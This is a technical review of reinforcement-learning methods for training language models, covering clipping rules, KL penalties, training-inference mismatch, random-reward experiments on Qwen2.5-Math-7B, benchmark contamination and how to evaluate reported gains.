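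CISPO thus keeps the correction and drops the part of clipping that removes gradients, whereas Zhang, Kim and colleagues found that GRPO needed that part of clipping but not the correction. CISPO also resembles V-trace, which did worse than PPO's objective in the large robot study by Andrychowicz and colleagues. That study often reused data much more heavily, so its result may not carry over. A direct comparison on Countdown would be informative, because CISPO limits the influence of extreme ratios and the GRPO run without clipping did not.

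Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, derive a different bound for each token. For a small change, the KL divergence between two policies is approximately

$$\frac12\sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,(w_a-1)^2$$

so the same ratio costs much more for a likely token than for a rare one. At a ratio of 1.2, a token with probability 0.8 contributes 0.016 to this sum and a token with probability 0.01 contributes 0.0002. Their method, Riemannian Isometric Policy Optimization (RIPO), gives each token the same allowance by setting $\epsilon=\sqrt{\delta/\pi_{\text{old}}}$, where $\delta$ is a chosen constant. The table shows the probability beyond which a token with a positive advantage loses its gradient, with $\delta=0.02$ for RIPO:

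| Rule | Token starting at 0.01 | Token starting at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO or GRPO | 0.012 | 0.96 |
| DAPO | 0.0128 | No limit |
| RIPO | 0.024 | 0.93 |
| CISPO | No limit | No limit |

Cai and colleagues report relative gains over GRPO of up to 60% on AIME 2024. But equal allowances for the sampled tokens do not imply equal changes in the policy. When a token's probability rises from 0.8 to 0.93, the total probability of the others must fall from 0.2 to 0.07. The formula behind LGPO includes this effect, and by that measure RIPO's limit still allows the likely token about five times as much KL divergence as the rare one. If the formula applies in both directions, it also gives no lower limit for tokens with probabilities below 0.02. DAPO kept its lower bound tight to avoid pushing the probabilities of such tokens toward zero.

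Other researchers have adopted some of these rules. *ACLArena* (2026) trains agents on a sequence of tasks and uses GSPO at every stage. *TACLer* (2026) raises the upper clipping bound and removes the KL penalty, as DAPO did. The Qwen team used GSPO to train its open-weight Qwen3 models, but went back to token-level ratios in a later study of stability.

### KL penalties, normalisation and gradient limits

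The KL penalty is less common now than in early RLHF work. DAPO omits it because a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. A program that checks answers is also harder to exploit than a learned reward model, which weakens one of the main reasons for the penalty. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) says that many recent works omit the penalty because they already use clipping. This is a poor reason because clipping does not limit the total distance from the starting model.

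The strength of the penalty also matters. Zheng, Dou and colleagues stabilised RLHF with a coefficient of 0.05, and note that Anthropic had used 0.001 and seen no significant effect. GRPO also failed in the one-update runs with a coefficient of 0.001. These coefficients aren't strictly comparable because the rewards had different scales, but a failure at 0.001 is little evidence of how a stronger penalty would perform.

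Advantage normalisation is also changing. DAPO still divides by the group's standard deviation, but *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes omitting this division as recent practice. The Dr. GRPO result suggests that omitting it can make training less dependent on clipping.

Methods also differ in how they normalise for response length. GRPO averages over the tokens in each response and then over responses, so a token in a response of 10,000 tokens has a hundredth of the weight of a token in a response of 100. DAPO gives every token equal weight. This added only one point on AIME, but DAPO reports that it made training more stable and kept response length from growing unhealthily.

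Not all the techniques that help PPO on robot tasks help it train language models. Zheng, Dou and colleagues found that reward scaling made no clear difference to RLHF training, although Engstrom and colleagues had found it necessary for the highest rewards on robot tasks. In the RLHF study, normalising rewards and clipping them to a narrow range did help. Changing the limit on the gradient's length had no visible effect, but Zheng, Dou and colleagues kept the limit. Limiting both the advantages and the critic's loss caused conflicts, so they advise against combining such techniques.

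### When sampling and training software disagree

Language model training usually runs on two different programs. An inference engine such as vLLM or SGLang generates the responses quickly, and a training engine such as Megatron computes the gradients. They perform the same calculations in slightly different ways, so they can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights. Zheng, Lin and colleagues split the full importance ratio accordingly:

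$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}}=\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{old}}$ is the sampling policy as the inference engine computes it, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the same policy in the training engine. The first factor measures the mismatch between engines, and the second measures how far the policy has moved since sampling.

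Suppose the inference engine gave a token a probability of 0.50, the training engine gives it 0.55, and an update raises it to 0.605. The correct ratio is 1.21. A common recipe recomputes the old probability in the training engine, which gives a ratio of 1.10 and leaves out the mismatch between the engines. Before the update, this recipe gives a ratio of 1, though the correct ratio is already 1.10. Training with one update per batch can therefore be slightly off-policy even when every measured ratio is 1.

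This narrows the claim that the importance correction is unnecessary. Zhang, Kim and colleagues removed the factor for policy movement, which is close to 1 after two or four small updates. The mismatch factor, which was not part of the ratio they tested, can matter more. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) reports that mismatch can trigger instability and degrade the model, and tracks the mismatch through the spread of the token ratios between the two engines.

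One remedy is to include the mismatch between the training and inference engines in the importance ratio, usually with a cap on extreme values. Another is to make both engines produce identical results, which can slow them down. Zheng, Lin and colleagues combine the first remedy with the decoupled objective of Hilton and colleagues. They use the inference engine's probabilities for the correction but decide whether to clip based only on how much the policy has changed since sampling, so a numerical difference between engines alone doesn't trigger clipping.

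Mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny numerical difference or an update can change which experts process a token. Zheng, Liu and colleagues found that each update to a 48-layer model changed about 10% of the experts activated for the same response. These changes make token ratios fluctuate sharply, and GRPO needed Routing Replay, which stores the experts chosen for each token and reuses them during the updates, to converge normally. GSPO did not need Routing Replay, because the average over a whole response is less sensitive to changes in individual tokens.

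The original version of Routing Replay reuses the experts that the training engine chose under the old policy, which deals only with routing changes caused by policy updates. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced a version that reuses the inference engine's choices, which also reduces the mismatch between engines. In the Qwen team's experiments with token-level ratios, training with several updates per batch needed both clipping and Routing Replay to stay stable.

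Both versions add some bias, because they train the model with experts that it might no longer choose. The second version can change even the first update on each batch, which the original leaves unaffected. *PR2* (2026) shows that the resulting gradient error depends on how far the model's current choices have drifted from the stored ones, and trains a small predictor to anticipate the drift.

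## What random rewards reveal about biased updates

In ordinary training, an algorithm's bias is hard to see because informative rewards also push the policy toward higher reward. Random rewards remove that push. If accuracy still changes in the same direction across runs, the cause must be the algorithm or how the experimenters measure accuracy.

### The coin-flip test

Suppose each response earns a reward of 1 or 0 by coin flip, regardless of its content. Every policy then has an expected reward of 0.5, so the true policy gradient is zero. GRPO's average gradient is also zero on the first update after sampling. The advantages in a group add up to zero, and because the rewards don't depend on the responses, each response's advantage averages to zero. Dividing by the group's standard deviation doesn't change this.

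The policy still changes when rewards are random. In a group of 16 responses, coin flips reward some and not others, and the update makes the rewarded ones more likely. These updates are pure gradient noise, so the policy takes a random walk. A single run can gain or lose accuracy by luck, so only an average over many runs can reveal a bias.

Even that average needs careful interpretation, because unbiased steps in the parameters can change accuracy on average. If noise moves the logit of a correct answer up or down by 0.5 with equal chance, a probability of 0.85 becomes 0.90 or 0.77, which averages 0.84. With the same noise, a probability of 0.15 becomes 0.16 on average. In this simple case, noise slightly raises average accuracy on problems the model usually fails and slightly lowers it on problems the model usually solves.

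### Gains without information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran the test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They trained it with GRPO on competition problems, using eight updates per batch, a clipping bound of 0.2 and no KL penalty. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the 500 problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. The table shows how much its score rose after 300 steps with different rewards.

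| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that had been the model's most common one | 24.1 |
| Winning a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points whether the probability of a random reward was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001. At 0.001, only about one of the 64 prompts in a batch had any difference in reward among its 16 responses. Adam may explain how such a sparse signal could change the model, since it makes larger updates relative to the gradient when recent gradients have been small. At a probability of 0, every reward was the same and accuracy did not change.

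Other model families, including Llama and OLMo, rarely gained from random or incorrect rewards, and some models got worse. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved more slowly than the 7-billion-parameter model. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but the gains from spurious rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, whose questions postdate all the models. Each AIME test has only 30 questions, so small differences in score mean little.

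Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to what they call code reasoning, in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python while solving a problem and predicts the program's output without being able to run it. The model did this in 65% of its responses before training and in up to 95.6% after training on random rewards. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for those without. If both accuracy rates had stayed the same, the shift to code would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 points, roughly half of the gain.

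An experiment by Shao and colleagues supports this account. They made the untrained model begin every response with a statement that it would use Python, and its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same statement lowered the accuracy of the Llama and OLMo models they tested. Random rewards can therefore help only if the habits they strengthen happen to be useful.

### A low starting point

The prompting result also shows how easily this model's score can rise without training. When Shao and colleagues instead used a paragraph of lorem ipsum, the Latin-like placeholder text, as the prompt, accuracy rose to 68.8%, almost as high as after 300 steps of training on random rewards. Not every meaningless prompt helped, but this one shows that 49.4% greatly understates what the model could already do.

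Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found a likely reason. Qwen's official chat template, the standard text that wraps each question, substantially lowers the base model's accuracy, probably because the model never saw the template in pretraining. Much of the apparent gain from training restores the accuracy the model already had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related objection to several reinforcement learning results, arguing that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat better prompting, which requires no training.

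This suggests that the model's score could rise without a biased gradient. If many small disturbances move the model out of a bad response format, a random walk could raise its score too. Nobody has tested this directly, and it would not explain why clipping should make a difference.

### How clipping could create a drift

The revised version of *Spurious Rewards*, presented at ICML 2026, names clipping as the source of the gains. The argument starts from the way PPO and GRPO clip samples according to the sign of the advantage. With a coin-flip reward, positive and negative advantages balance inside the clipping bounds. Outside them, clipping removes one sign and leaves the other. If $\mu$ is the average of the positive part of the advantage, the expected gradient for a sampled token with ratio $w$ is

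$$\begin{cases}+\mu\,\nabla_\theta w&\text{if } w<1-\epsilon\\[2pt]0&\text{if } 1-\epsilon<w<1+\epsilon\\[2pt]-\mu\,\nabla_\theta w&\text{if } w>1+\epsilon\end{cases}$$

The expected gradient pulls a ratio back whenever it leaves the bounds, but this affects common and rare tokens differently. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token that starts at a probability of 0.85 cannot pass the upper bound, because its probability would have to reach 1.02. Clipping can only remove downward pushes on this token, when its probability falls below 0.68, so any bias on the token's own samples is upward. A token that starts at 0.02 can pass either bound, at 0.016 or 0.024, so clipping can remove pushes in both directions. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping makes a model concentrate on what it already tends to write.

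But a fall from 0.85 to 0.68 within one batch is a large change, equal to almost a full unit in the token's logit. The drift can begin much sooner through the rare alternatives. Suppose a policy chooses action A with probability 0.85 and action B with probability 0.15, and the coin flips in the first minibatch move the logit by 0.24 in favour of one or the other, with equal chance:

- If the move favours B, its probability rises to 0.183 and its ratio to 1.22. In the next minibatch, clipping removes the samples of B that won their coin flips but keeps those that lost. The average update pushes B back down.
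- If the move favours A, B's probability falls to 0.122 and its ratio to 0.81. This is still within the bounds, so clipping removes nothing and the average update is zero.

On average, the two cases push the policy toward A, although neither action earned more. With a logit change of 0.3, B's ratio passes its bound in both cases, but the push back down is about 1.5 times as strong as the push back up. A's ratio stays well inside the bounds throughout.

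Oertell, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, observed this kind of drift in a bandit (a problem with a single state) with two actions that were equally good on average. REINFORCE did not drift toward either action, while GRPO moved toward whichever had been more likely at the start. The drift therefore doesn't depend on anything specific to language or mathematics. The experiment doesn't show whether the drift is strong enough to matter in a language model, where clipping is rare.

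### Experiments with clipping removed

Shao and colleagues tested their explanation by removing clipping in three ways: switching it off in the code, enlarging the minibatch to cover the whole batch, or shrinking the batch to the size of one minibatch. The last two prevent clipping by leaving only one update per batch. With clipping, random rewards consistently raised accuracy across seeds and increased the average probability of the sampled tokens. Without clipping, accuracy did not improve on average and token probabilities stayed roughly constant.

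The three methods differ in ways that the averages don't show. With one update per batch, accuracy stayed within a narrow range, but these runs made only an eighth as many updates, so a random walk would also have moved them less. Switching clipping off in the code kept all eight updates, which makes it the fairer comparison. Accuracy varied widely across those runs, and some reached high accuracy, so the average is hard to estimate from a few seeds.

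Oertell and colleagues compared whole algorithms on the same model. With correct rewards, RLOO and REBEL, which fits changes in log-probability to differences in reward, both improved accuracy. With random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under both methods, but PPO and GRPO could raise or lower it considerably. GRPO raised it on one seed and lowered it on another.

Oertell and colleagues blame shortcuts such as clipping and normalisation. Of these two, only clipping can bias the average gradient here, but an unbiased random walk might also produce one rise and one fall. The flat RLOO curves are hard to interpret because RLOO's updates are pure noise too and should also make the policy wander. The contrast with GRPO is informative only if both algorithms made the same number of updates, of similar size.

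Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the clipping experiment with nearly the same settings as Shao and colleagues and got the opposite result. Training on random rewards often improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B without clipping and sometimes made it worse with clipping. Six more runs at each of two tighter clipping bounds, 0.15 and 0.1, also gave mixed results. The runs that improved reached about 70% regardless of the bound, close to the 68.8% the model scored without training when prompted with placeholder text.

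They also measured how often clipping occurred. GRPO usually clips less than 1% of tokens, and in these runs the share averaged about 0.1% and never exceeded 0.2%. From this they derived that, for a typical response, the average absolute value of the unclipped surrogate is at least 17 times that of the change upper clipping makes to it. They conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

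That conclusion is too strong. With random rewards, the unclipped surrogate is noise that changes sign from one response to the next, but a clipping bias could keep the same direction. Over many updates, a steady bias accumulates faster than independent noise. If the bias were 1/17 as large as the noise in each update, the accumulated bias would match the accumulated noise after about 290 updates, and 300 steps with eight updates each give 2,400 updates.

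The limit also applies to the surrogate's value, not its gradient. For a token with a ratio of 1.22 and an advantage of 1, clipping lowers the surrogate by only 0.02 but removes the token's whole gradient. This doesn't show that the bias is large, since 17 is only a lower limit and the actual bias could be far smaller. Runs without clipping also improved, which is better evidence against Shao and colleagues' explanation.

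It is unclear why the two experiments disagree. Chen and colleagues say their prompt asked for the final answer in a box and Shao and colleagues' prompt did not. But Shao and colleagues report using Qwen's default prompt, which includes that request. The runs vary so much that chance may explain part of the disagreement.

### Clipping and entropy

The two groups agree more closely on how clipping affects the policy's randomness. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability across responses, and it is zero when one response is certain. In Chen and colleagues' runs with random rewards, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. This fits Shao and colleagues' finding that clipping raised the average token probability.

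The rise without clipping comes from the same curvature that makes unbiased noise change average probabilities. For a policy with two actions, let $p$ be the probability of one of them and $z$ its logit. The second derivative of the entropy $\mathcal H$ is

$$\frac{d^2\mathcal H}{dz^2}=-p(1-p)\big[1+(1-2p)\,z\big]$$

If noise moves $z$ up or down by $u$ with equal chance, the average change in entropy is about $u^2/2$ times this second derivative. At $p=0.5$ it is negative, so entropy falls. It becomes positive when one action's probability exceeds about 0.824, because a nearly certain policy has more room to become random than to become more certain. Chen and colleagues derive a similar condition for whole responses. They estimated it for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 training questions, and on 358 the policy was lopsided enough for noise to raise its entropy.

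With clipping, the push toward common actions works against this rise in entropy. Chen and colleagues prove an upper limit on the entropy change that includes the effect of clipping, and their experiments show a net fall. A standard first-order formula misses both the rise and the push because it predicts the entropy change from the covariance between a response's log-probability and its advantage, which is zero when rewards are random.

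However, lower entropy does not reliably improve accuracy. Some of Chen and colleagues' runs improved as entropy rose, and others got worse as it fell. One reason is that concentrating probability helps only if it favors the right answer. If a model answers a problem correctly 60% of the time and spreads its other responses over many wrong answers, concentration tends to raise its accuracy, but it tends to lower accuracy when a wrong answer is the most common one. On a harder set of training problems from past AIME competitions, clipped training with random rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fluctuate with little overall gain.

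### Memorised benchmark problems

Wu and colleagues give a different reason why Qwen's most common answers are so often right. Its training data may have included the test problems. They prompted each model with the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let it continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered correctly in 53.6%. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, Qwen reproduced none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

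This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data. Results from the same test are also consistent with the AIME results. Given 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the 2024 problems exactly but none of the 2025 problems, on which the gains from spurious rewards largely disappeared.

To test whether contamination explained the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with long expressions and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved accuracy steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement. Inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers, quickly damaged the model. Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination rather than general mathematical ability.

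The experiment supports the contamination explanation but doesn't rule out the alternative. Besides being new, the problems differ from MATH-500 in requiring exact arithmetic over many steps, and the model's tendency to write code may help less with that than with competition mathematics. A closer comparison would be to train on ordinary problems with random rewards and test on new problems of the same kind. AIME 2025 comes close to this, but it is very small.

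Contamination also can't fully explain the improvement, because random rewards contain no information about which answers the model has memorised. Something in the training has to make those answers more likely. Clipping could do this by favouring common tokens, and noise could do it by disrupting a bad response format. Contamination would then explain why making those answers more likely raises the score.

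*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for this switch inside the network and identifies layers that appear to turn memorised answers on. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A model could also go from wrong to right by writing code or following the answer format, so this definition partly assumes what the study tries to show.

### Which models gain

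Chen and colleagues dispute that contamination is necessary for gains from random rewards. They report such gains in QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, and in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, the distilled Llama model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply. With clipping, it improved without collapsing, so clipping can stabilise training even when the rewards are random.

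These results show that gains from random rewards are not unique to Qwen's mathematics models. They are weaker evidence against contamination as the explanation. Chen and colleagues list Llama among the families with no reported contamination, but they also say that the distilled model's base and teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

They explain why stronger models gain more with what they call a reward-misalignment model. Suppose a group of $G$ responses contains $n_c$ correct ones. With accurate rewards, the correct responses would together earn $n_c(1-n_c/G)$ more than if each had received the group's average. Random rewards usually give them less, and the shortfall $\Delta$ is the damage:

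$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\Delta)=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{4G}$$

In a group of 16 responses, the expected damage is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, and its variance falls from 1 to 0.44. Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models therefore suffer less damage and are more likely to improve.

The variance may help explain why strong models have smoother accuracy curves, but this analysis does not explain why they improve. The expected damage always equals the full advantage that accurate rewards would have given, so correct responses receive no advantage on average, however strong the model is. The damage is smaller for strong models only because accurate rewards would have given them a smaller advantage. The formula is also symmetric, so the expected damage is the same for a model with 2 correct responses out of 16 as for one with 14.

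Chen and colleagues add that in strong models, more of the damage comes from failing to reward correct responses than from rewarding wrong ones. The average update is still zero, so any consistent improvement has to come from something outside the model, such as clipping, the curvature effects of noise, or a starting score that is easy to raise.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

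The main disagreement is over whether the gains depend on clipping. Shao and colleagues found consistent gains only with clipping, while Chen and colleagues often found gains without it. Comparing clipped and unclipped runs can't settle this by itself, because removing clipping also makes training less stable. A second disagreement is over whether the gains require memorised test problems.

Symmetric clipping, the rule in Döring and colleagues' proof, could separate the two effects because it ignores the sign of the advantage. With coin-flip rewards, positive and negative advantages then balance at every ratio, so the expected gradient is zero throughout the batch. (This requires one pass over the batch, with all responses to a prompt in the same minibatch.) Symmetric clipping still filters out samples with extreme ratios, so it keeps some of the stabilising effect without the bias. The explanations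 predict different results:

| Explanation | PPO's clipping | Symmetric clipping | No clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping bias strengthens useful habits | Consistent gain | No consistent gain | No consistent gain |
| Noise disturbs a bad response format | Gain | Gain | Gain, unless training collapses |

All three versions would need the same prompt, the same number of updates and enough seeds. If final accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, 20 seeds per version would give each average a standard error of 2.2 points. That would be easily enough to detect a consistent gain of 20 points, but not one of 2. Testing every run on both MATH-500 and a large set of new problems of similar difficulty would check for contamination, because gains caused by memorised answers should appear only on MATH-500.

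### When errors in the reward harm, do nothing or help

A coin flip is an extreme case of an inaccurate reward. Most inaccurate rewards contain some information, so they have a real gradient that can point toward or away from better responses. The reward for wrong answers in Shao and colleagues' experiments may be an example. They suggest that many of these answers were close to correct, so the reward mostly reinforced sound reasoning. To earn the reward, a response also had to contain an answer the checker could read.

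Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out when such errors matter. They compare a proxy reward, which the algorithm maximises, with the true reward, which people care about. Their analysis covers a softmax policy with one prompt, exact gradients and very small steps. In the simplest case, where training on one response doesn't directly change the logits of the others, the logit $z_y$ of response $y$ changes at the rate

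$$\frac{dz_y}{dt}=\pi(y)\,\big(r_P(y)-V_P\big)$$

where $r_P(y)$ is the proxy reward of $y$ and $V_P$ is the policy's average proxy reward. A response therefore gains quickly only if it is both better than average and already fairly likely.

Two kinds of proxy reward error do little harm. If a response's proxy reward is wrong but still below the policy's initial average reward, the response generally won't gain probability, so its exact reward hardly matters unless it is the best response. An error on a very unlikely response also has little effect, because the response's gradient is multiplied by its probability. For this to hold, the response's initial probability must be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time.

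An error can even help when a mediocre response is much more likely than the best one. Suppose there are three responses with the following probabilities and true rewards. The last two columns show how fast their logits change at the start, first with the true reward and then with a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre response 0:

| Response | Probability | True reward | Rate with true reward | Rate with proxy |
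|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.60 | 0 | −0.123 | −0.006 |
| Mediocre | 0.39 | 0.5 | +0.115 | −0.004 |
| Best | 0.01 | 1 | +0.008 | +0.010 |

With the true reward, the mediocre response's logit rises about 14 times as fast as the best one's. By the time the mediocre response has about 99% of the probability, the best one has fallen from 1% to about 0.3%, and this low probability slows further progress. With the proxy, only the best response's logit rises. Shang and colleagues prove that mediocre responses can stall training this way for arbitrarily long.

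A proxy that gives a bad response the highest reward is a familiar problem, but the same mechanism can make a middling reward harmful too. The policy can get stuck on the bad response for a long time, even though a better one would earn more. In experiments, giving partial credit to partly correct responses could also hurt training when the initial model was much more likely to produce them than fully correct ones.

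Shang and colleagues also used the theory to evaluate reward models for RLHF. The usual measure is how often a reward model ranks a better response above a worse one, which gives every mistake equal weight. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, versions that weight mistakes by their likely effect on training usually predicted the trained model's performance better, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

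The theory covers errors in the reward but not errors that the algorithm adds. With exact gradients, a coin-flip reward is equivalent to a constant reward of 0.5, so the policy would not move. Any gains from random rewards must come from things this analysis leaves out, including sampling noise and clipping.

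## How to read a reinforcement learning result on a language model

Most papers on language model training show reward or benchmark accuracy rising as training goes on. Random rewards can produce such a curve too, so the curve alone does not reveal what the training did. Researchers use rising curves to support three different claims, and each needs its own control:

| Claim | What else could explain the curve | Control |
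|---|---|---|
| The reward carried information | Training fixed the answer format or strengthened old habits | The same run with random rewards, and the untrained model with its best prompt |
| The new objective beat the old one | A better learning rate, more compute or a lucky run | The old objective with the same stabilisers, its own learning-rate search, equal compute and several training seeds |
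| The model gained an ability it lacked | The model solves more reliably what it could already solve sometimes, or recalls answers | Many attempts by the untrained model, on problems newer than the model |

All three claims need more than one model family, since Qwen's mathematics models gained from coin-flip rewards and Llama and OLMo models rarely did.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points on MATH-500 when trained with correct rewards and 21.4 points when trained with random ones. The 7.7-point difference is a better estimate of what the information in the rewards added than the full 29.1 points, though it is a rough one unless both runs have several seeds.

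### Re-evaluated gains

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores vary when the model stays the same. It tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points, partly because each of its 30 questions is worth 3.3 points. Changing the sampling temperature, which sets how random the answers are, also moved scores by up to 15 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters moved them by up to 8 points.

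They then tested published models on one software stack, averaging ten runs on AIME and three on MATH-500. Some of the results, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B (starting model) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (starting model) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
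| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |

The reported gains for Open-RS were 10 to 15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain. The starting score matters as much as the final one. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 64.3% on MATH-500 in their evaluation but 49.4% in the random-reward experiments. Measured from the higher score, the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards in those experiments would shrink to 14.2 points.

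LIMR and Oat-Zero gained 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 but almost nothing on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, but memorised 2024 problems or the difficulty of the 2025 test could also explain it. The starting model scores less than half as much on the 2025 test as on the 2024 one.

Their scepticism goes slightly too far in one respect. They note that the improvements on AIME 2024 fall within the spread of the starting model's individual runs, but an average of ten runs is much more precise than a single run. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points is about three standard errors, and FastCuRL's 7.6 is nearly four, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain either. However, each score comes from one trained model, and retesting that model can't show whether a second training run would do as well.

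Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning on written solutions generalised better than reinforcement learning. The comparison is unequal because larger models wrote many of those solutions, which contain information that a right-or-wrong reward does not.

### Giving the old objective a fair chance

A method can easily seem better than it is when the baseline's learning rate is poorly tuned. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compared plain GRPO with a version that adds a filter, which raised the share of groups with mixed rewards from 47% to 59%. Over 24 seeds on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the filter improved accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. This gain was real, but doubling plain GRPO's learning rate also improved accuracy by 1.9 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 3.3.

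Checking the learning rate matters most when a paper proposes a new clipping rule. On the robot tasks, SPO tied with PPO at a well-chosen learning rate but beat it by a wide margin at a higher one, so a paper that tested only the higher rate would have reported a large win for SPO. Tolerating a wider range of learning rates is useful, but it is a different advantage from reaching a higher best score.

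Some recent papers tune their baselines. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) tries three learning rates for GRPO, from 0.000001 to 0.000004. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares GRPO with fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses, and uses all 27 of its tuning runs on the fine-tuning. If GRPO wins, a poorly tuned baseline is unlikely to be the reason, but a loss would be ambiguous because GRPO itself was not tuned.

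A short search can find good settings for each method and still rank the methods wrongly. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) tested 200 configurations for each algorithm and dataset on control tasks. On continuous control, most of the improvement in the best score came within 25 to 50 configurations, but the ranking of algorithms took more configurations to settle. Settings caused more variation than random seeds in 92% of cases.

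Compute is hard to equalise because matching methods on one measure can leave them unequal on another. *Baseline-Free Policy Optimization for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) trained networks to plan routes. GRPO beat every other method after equal numbers of epochs, but it made eight times as many gradient updates per epoch. With equal updates, it came within 1.6% of a method called POMO but did not beat it. Equal updates aren't obviously fairer, since POMO then needed eight times as many epochs. In language model training, generating responses takes a large share of the compute. If a method discards half its prompts because all responses to each one received the same reward, it must generate twice as many responses per update. Plotting its results against updates therefore makes it look more efficient than it is.

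Results also vary with the training seed. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model of about a billion parameters twice with the same settings. One run peaked at step 150 and then lost 3.3 points, while the other peaked at the last step. Reporting each method's best checkpoint can make such noise look like a real advantage.

*Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) gives an idea of how many runs a comparison needs. Over three training runs each, Dr. GRPO beat GRPO by 6.1 points on MATH-500, where the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.4. On AIME 2024 it led by only 0.7 points, with a standard deviation of up to 1.4. With a standard deviation of 1.4, detecting a true difference of 2 points with 80% probability takes about 8 runs per method, and detecting 1 point takes about 31.

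The more variants a study compares, the more likely one is to win by luck. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 variants of DPO with five seeds each. DPO is a method that learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. One variant, ORPO, beat standard DPO by 4.1 points, with a p-value of 0.013. If all the variants were equally good, 19 independent comparisons would still have a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value that low. The study's significance threshold, corrected for the number of comparisons, was 0.0026, so ORPO's gain was not statistically significant.

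Which method has the higher average over several tests can also depend on the smallest test. When Zhang, Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, LGPO's average was one point above GRPO's. LGPO was 5.8 points ahead on AIME 2024 and 3.2 behind on OlympiadBench, a much larger test. Without AIME 2024, GRPO would have led 40.0 to 39.4.

### Many techniques in one codebase

Papers on GRPO variants often contradict each other, partly because they use different models and data. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the named variants as GRPO with one or two parts swapped, which suggests testing the parts separately. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in a single codebase in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, both base versions and "aligned" versions that had already been trained further, and varied the difficulty of the training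 problems.

| Technique | Where it helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the upper clipping bound | Aligned models | Base models |
| Equal weight for every token | Base models | Aligned models |
| Not dividing advantages by the standard deviation | Easy problems | Hard problems, where it made little difference |
| Ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | A limit of 8,000 tokens | A limit of 20,000 tokens |

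Both sides of a dispute can therefore be right about their own experiments. A plausible cause of the clipping result is that only about 0.3% of the base models' tokens reached a clipping bound.

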